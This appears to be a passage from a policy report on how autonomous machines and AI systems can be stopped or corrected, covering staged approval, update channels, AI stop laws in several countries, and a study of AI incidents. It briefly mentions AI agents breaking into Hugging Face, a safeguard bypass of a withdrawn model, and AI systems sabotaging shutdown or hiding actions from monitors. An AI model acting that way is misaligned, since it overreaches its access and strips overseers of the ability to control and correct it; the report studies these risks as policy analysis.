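| Waymo and the towed truck | One | Yes | Yes, wirelessly | No | Other taxis | 0.1 |
| Tesla Autopilot | One | Yes | Yes, wirelessly | No | Driving by hand | 7.5, with the remedy in dispute |
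| Train control | About 40 railways had to fit it | Yes | No, it needed new equipment | No | None for most of the traffic | 51, or 12 from the law |
| Drone identification | Many, plus hobbyists | Partly | Partly | Software and designs only | Add-on modules | 5, for owners who comply |
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical companies | No | No | No | Yes, after some years | 22 in rich countries, 36 elsewhere |
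| Strong encryption | Anyone who can program | No | No | Yes | The Clipper chip, which buyers rejected | Never |

Seven hand-picked cases can't prove a general rule, but some comparisons are informative. The 737 MAX and the railways both involved few companies, and the authorities could find every aircraft and locomotive. Yet protecting the trains took decades, compared with two years for repairing the aircraft. Airlines could fly other models while Boeing worked on a repair, so the FAA could ground the MAX without halting air travel. Halting the unprotected trains would have stopped much of the country's rail traffic.

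Regulators don't need to trace each unit of a technology if they control something that every user needs, as they did with new CFC gas. Encryption had no such bottleneck, because a user needed only a copy of the program, and one surviving copy was enough to make millions more. AI models with published parameters are much the same, except that running a large one requires powerful computers, which may still give regulators some control. Mines pose a different problem, because a treaty can stop an army from laying new ones but doesn't disarm those already in the ground.

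A widespread technology is therefore most likely to be corrected if a few companies control the machines or their supplies, if copying is expensive, and if people can manage without the technology while it is being fixed. A fleet of delivery robots from one manufacturer would probably meet these conditions in its first years. If a city then closed its other delivery services, people might no longer be able to manage without the robots.

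### Staged approval and permits that expire

Regulators can make later corrections easier by preparing before the technology spreads. Staged approval would require makers to expand a fleet gradually, as Rushby described for aircraft. Suppose a fleet starts with 1,000 machines and doubles every year, and an undiscovered fault causes one accident per 1,000 machines per year. The first three years bring 1, 2 and 4 accidents. If the regulator concludes from these seven that there is a fault, and the repair takes another two years, the growing fleet has 8 and then 16 more accidents. Holding the fleet at 4,000 machines during the repair would cut those 24 accidents to 8, and stopping the machines would prevent all 24.

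Staged approval delays deployment. If the machines are safer than what they replace, each extra stage leaves people exposed to the older danger for longer. Large companies can also afford to wait for approval more easily than small ones, so staged approval may protect established companies, a risk Dickinson warns about. A small first stage also won't reveal a problem that appears only in large fleets, such as hundreds of robotaxis waiting for the same remote staff.

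If a permit for autonomous machines has an expiry date, the machines have to stop on that date unless somebody renews it, much as a spring closes a valve when the power fails. Under a permit with no expiry date, they keep running until an official builds a case against them. American nuclear reactors get an initial licence of up to 40 years, which is far too long for software that changes every month. A permit for a new kind of autonomous machine might last two years.

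When permits expire, a paperwork backlog can halt safe machines, which is the legal equivalent of a spurious trip. Short permits also discourage investment, because a company may not spend money on a depot that it could lose the right to use in two years. If officials respond by renewing every permit automatically, the expiry date no longer protects anyone. Expiry also becomes less effective as people come to depend on the technology. Congress set the railways a firm deadline, but extended it when enforcement would have stopped the trains.

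### Mandatory incident reports

Suppose ten companies each own 100 machines of the same design, and each company has one failure in a year. Each company may well blame bad luck, but a regulator who receives all ten reports can see whether the same part failed every time. Partly for this reason, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance.

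Reporting takes staff time, and the totals are easy to misread. A company whose cars automatically send crash data will report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, even if its cars are no more dangerous. Companies may also leave out damaging facts, as California accused Cruise of doing when it suspended the company's driverless permits. Heavy penalties for concealment help, but companies have more reason to conceal incidents if regulators also punish the incidents themselves heavily.

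Collecting reports helps only if somebody acts on them. Before both breakers stuck at Salem, plants had already recorded failures of single breakers of the same type, but nobody corrected the problem in time. A reporting rule could therefore set a threshold in advance, such as three similar failures in a year, at which the fleet must stop growing until investigators have explained the failures. A low threshold will sometimes stop a fleet's growth because of a coincidence.

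### An update channel and its dangers

Regulators can also require manufacturers to keep a way of correcting machines they have already sold. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires security updates for most connected products for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The main obligations are due to apply from December 2027.

An automatic update can correct many more machines than a recall. Suppose a maker has to correct 1 million machines. If 70% of owners respond to a letter asking them to visit a workshop, 300,000 machines keep the fault, compared with 10,000 if an automatic update reaches 99% of the machines. But the maker has to pay engineers to support old models, and it may go out of business before the machines wear out. A regulator could require it to deposit its code and some money with a third party so that another company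 could take over, although that company might still struggle with an unfamiliar system.

A more serious drawback is that whoever controls the channel can change every machine at once. Attackers inserted malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them by the time the attack was discovered in 2020. A mistake can spread the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

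The update channel is therefore a possible source of common-cause failure in a fleet of autonomous machines. Makers can reduce this risk by sending each update to 1% of the fleet first and requiring two separate organisations to approve it. Both precautions delay urgent repairs, and an attacker can write code that stays inactive until the update has reached the whole fleet.

A maker could also put the failsafe on a separate controller that no remote update can alter. An attacker who takes over the main software then can't disable the failsafe with a remote update, but the maker can't correct it that way either. This suits a simple, thoroughly checked failsafe such as a speed limiter. It is much worse for a pedestrian detector, which may need frequent corrections that would each require a visit to every machine.

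## Laws that require AI systems to be stoppable

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off. Few laws require AI companies to keep that ability, and fewer specify who may order a shutdown. In June 2026 the American government nevertheless got one company to switch off two leading models, using rules meant for exports.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers (programs that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model). Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

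On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards, but it did not publish the order or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts". It then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after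 the order.

The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model, one that runs only on servers its developer controls, switched off within hours. But the conditions were easy, because the company obeyed, the models did not resist, and the feared danger was misuse by people. The stop was also crude, because an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. The government has not shared the evidence needed to judge whether it was a spurious trip.

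### Stop duties in Europe and Asia

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known stop requirement. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in machinery, to build in a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one, although working this out is the hardest part of the design for a chemical plant or a robotaxi.

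The system's user, called the deployer, assigns a person to oversee it, and the button is for that person. Perez notes that no public authority may press it. In a fully autonomous system, the button is not expected to be pressed in time unless a runtime monitor can press it. A recital, which explains the Act but is not binding by itself, comes closer to what such a system needs: built-in limits that the system cannot override.

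Other articles add slower controls. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and may give it up to 15 working days to do so. The European Commission can make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

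Companies do not yet have to build the stop button. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to shut a system down to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company could be asked for a shutdown it has no means of carrying out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January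 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into it.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can then also require a suspension or recall. China's rules let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations. China's 2026 rules for chatbots that imitate people require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

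Perez examined 40 instruments on AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and Korea's older law provide a way to stop a system while it is operating. None of the 40 specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart, or on what evidence. Process plants normally settle this by staying shut down until someone deliberately resets them.

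The survey's count leaves out laws about particular machines, so it understates officials' powers to stop driverless lorries. Texas, for example, requires officials to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition. An AI agent that can send emails, write software and move money has no equivalent authorisation for officials to suspend.

### American bills

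Congress has considered several ways to fill this gap. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would cover a model only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

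Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual abilities, or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", in proportion to the danger. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's parameters and records, and confirm that it had complied. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order at $20 million a day.

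A covered incident could be unintended conduct by an AI system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also be an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody was hurt. Covering sabotage and concealment is the most useful part of the bill because it would let the government act before a disaster. Perez objects that the bill still reacts to incidents that have already happened, and that orders would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting.

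The secretary would also need to know about the incident. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it, and no shutdown power would have shortened that delay.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. This limits government power, but it leaves the decision to the party that would lose money by stopping the model. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection prevented passage by unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further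 delay.

Other proposals concern the development or release of AI systems. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

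| Law or bill | Who may order or trigger a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's assigned overseer | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | The head of any central government agency | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies, as well as the developer or provider | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Before a House subcommittee, not law in early October 2026 |
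| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Fast-track attempt failed in September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | Pending in the House in September 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but the law does not give that authority the power to stop the model.

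Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but not for halting a model that is already running. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers controls and audits but does not provide for halting a system.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. He settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance or by his own judgement. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

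In 972 of these cases (80%), nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. An automatic or built-in technical mechanism stopped the system in only 32.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 cases someone had a stop available and did not use it, and that in the other 632 a stop was possible but missing. He called a missing stop a legal gap if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to require their use, and a technical gap if someone would have had to build the means.

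| Type of case | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agentic systems, with any type of harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last two rows, which matter most for autonomous systems, suggest that a new law letting officials stop such systems would often achieve little unless it also made companies build a working stop. But the numbers are small, and "agentic" here covers any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 30 technical gaps in the last row, 15 involve vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The 51 physical cases include 18 chatbots, mostly linked to self-harm or bad medical advice.

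The 80% figure is not a probability of failure on demand, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include accidents that a failsafe prevented. The count also depends on the definition of a stop, which is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of road testing after the death in Tempe as a stop, but he doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a child, because the harm was already complete.

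The overall finding that most gaps are legal is weaker still. One of Perez's coding rules classed all harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, because Perez considered the main gap to be the lack of a duty to remove the content. Both language models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases were counted as technical instead, the legal share of all 632 cases would fall from 80% to about 41%.

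The classifications also contain ordinary errors. In 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 cases on which both had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. The contrast between physical and informational harm is large enough that many such errors would not erase it, though he had not planned that comparison in advance.

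### Copies that nobody can recall

The June withdrawal worked because every request to Fable 5 went through servers that Anthropic controlled. An open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. Its developer cannot see the copies or switch them off.

An order to delete a model is hard to enforce even against one company. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The proof of deletion was a sworn statement from the company. With an open-weight model, officials would need such a statement from everyone who had downloaded it, and they would not have a complete list of those people. Websites can remove the file to prevent some new downloads, but existing copies would remain.

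The American bills mostly do not cover downloaded copies of a model. S.B. 1047 would have covered only versions that the developer still controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that run a model for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover someone running a downloaded model privately.

How long controlling the developer remains effective therefore depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. At that pace, if a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model may have it by April, and shutting down the closed model will no longer keep the ability out of circulation. The Fable 5 withdrawal alone took up 19 days, about a fifth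 of that lag. The EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay more than five times as long as the lag.

An average lag is only a rough guide to any particular danger. Epoch's estimate is based on general test scores, and the gap may have changed since. A developer may decide not to publish a model with a dangerous skill. But thieves could copy a closed model's parameters before any rival caught up, which would immediately end the developer's control.

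Open-weight models have one safety advantage for the owner of an autonomous machine. If the model runs on the owner's computers, the owner can stop it without asking another company, and no distant developer or government can withdraw it mid-task. This control protects the public only if the owner is willing to stop the model.

### Control through chips and data centres

A large model needs powerful computers to run, even if its parameters are public, so some researchers want to place the stop at those computers. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. A different company may control each one. No law in his survey covers the servers, chips, or power supply.

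In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave preliminary ratings of how ready various controls were. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the most dangerous AI development. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, or monitoring and restricting the work done there. Controls built into the chips and limits on consumer computers received the lowest rating, which means that not even working prototypes exist.

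Cutting power to a data centre to stop one agent would also cut off the centre's other customers, which may include a hospital and a bank. The operator can instead shut down one customer's programs, but it first has to know which customer is running the agent. An agent that has accounts with several providers may keep running elsewhere.

Built-in chip controls could work more like a spring-loaded valve. Under one proposal that Perez describes, a chip would keep working only while its maker or a regulator periodically renewed its licence. Nobody would have to find the chip and send it a command to stop it, but a lost connection or an administrative error could stop it too. That might be dangerous if the chip were in a moving vehicle.

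Chips already in use would not have the new control, a problem similar to fitting safety equipment to old locomotives. Growth could reduce this problem faster than it did for the railways. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had the control from the start of that period, older chips would provide about a tenth of the total by the end. But a tenth of such a large total could still run many copies of a dangerous model.

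Chip controls also become less useful as programmers find ways to run capable models on cheaper machines. A drone or delivery robot that carries a small model on its own processor doesn't need a data centre. The means of stopping it has to be built into the machine or come from the law that licenses it, unless someone puts controls into ordinary consumer chips, which would affect far more people.

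Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that if governments waited until dangerous models had spread, control would require even more intrusive measures or might no longer be possible, which is another example of Collingridge's dilemma.

### The cost of a stop

People come to depend on systems that the law requires to be stoppable. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A sudden stop could also affect companies that do not know which model their suppliers use.

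If hospitals and other services that depend on an AI model have a backup, an official can justify shutting the model down on weaker evidence of danger. Suppose that shutting it down for a day would disrupt hospitals and cause two deaths, while leaving it on might cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Shutting it down saves lives on average only if the chance of disaster is above 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. If the hospitals have a backup that reduces the deaths from a shutdown to 0.2 on average, the threshold falls to 0.02%.

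The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government require companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier model. Perez goes further and proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. This would cost money even if the AI were never stopped. It would also help in an ordinary breakdown, so it is worth having regardless of how likely one thinks a runaway AI is.

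Governments could also misuse a power to stop AI systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. The June order supports this worry somewhat, because the government acted without publishing its legal basis or evidence. But the government was able to issue that order without a kill switch law. A law with clear limits might restrain officials more than the current ad hoc approach does.

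Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, receive an answer within five days and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Perez wants emergency orders to give reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show a fresh need, and state the conditions for resuming service. An expiry date protects against an official who forgets or refuses to end an order, but it could let a dangerous system resume service if officials miss the deadline.

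Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. A law that required only a documented kill switch would encourage this. Requiring regular tests, with results that outsiders can check, would make it harder for companies to satisfy the law with a switch that does not work.

An attacker who can send a valid stop command can disable a service that millions of people use. Perez recommends that the system verify who sent the command and whether the sender is authorized to order that particular stop. The agent must not be able to control these checks, or it could reject a real order. Requiring two agencies to approve each order would make forgery harder, but either agency could then delay a real emergency stop. Engineers face the same choice when they decide whether stopping a train requires a signal from one relay or two.

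Because a stop does not undo what an agent has already done, Perez suggests that the law require a delay before certain actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's transfers, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable. If the bank holds transfers for two hours and staff need 90 minutes to shut the agent down, they can still cancel its last transfers as long as someone notices the problem within half an hour.
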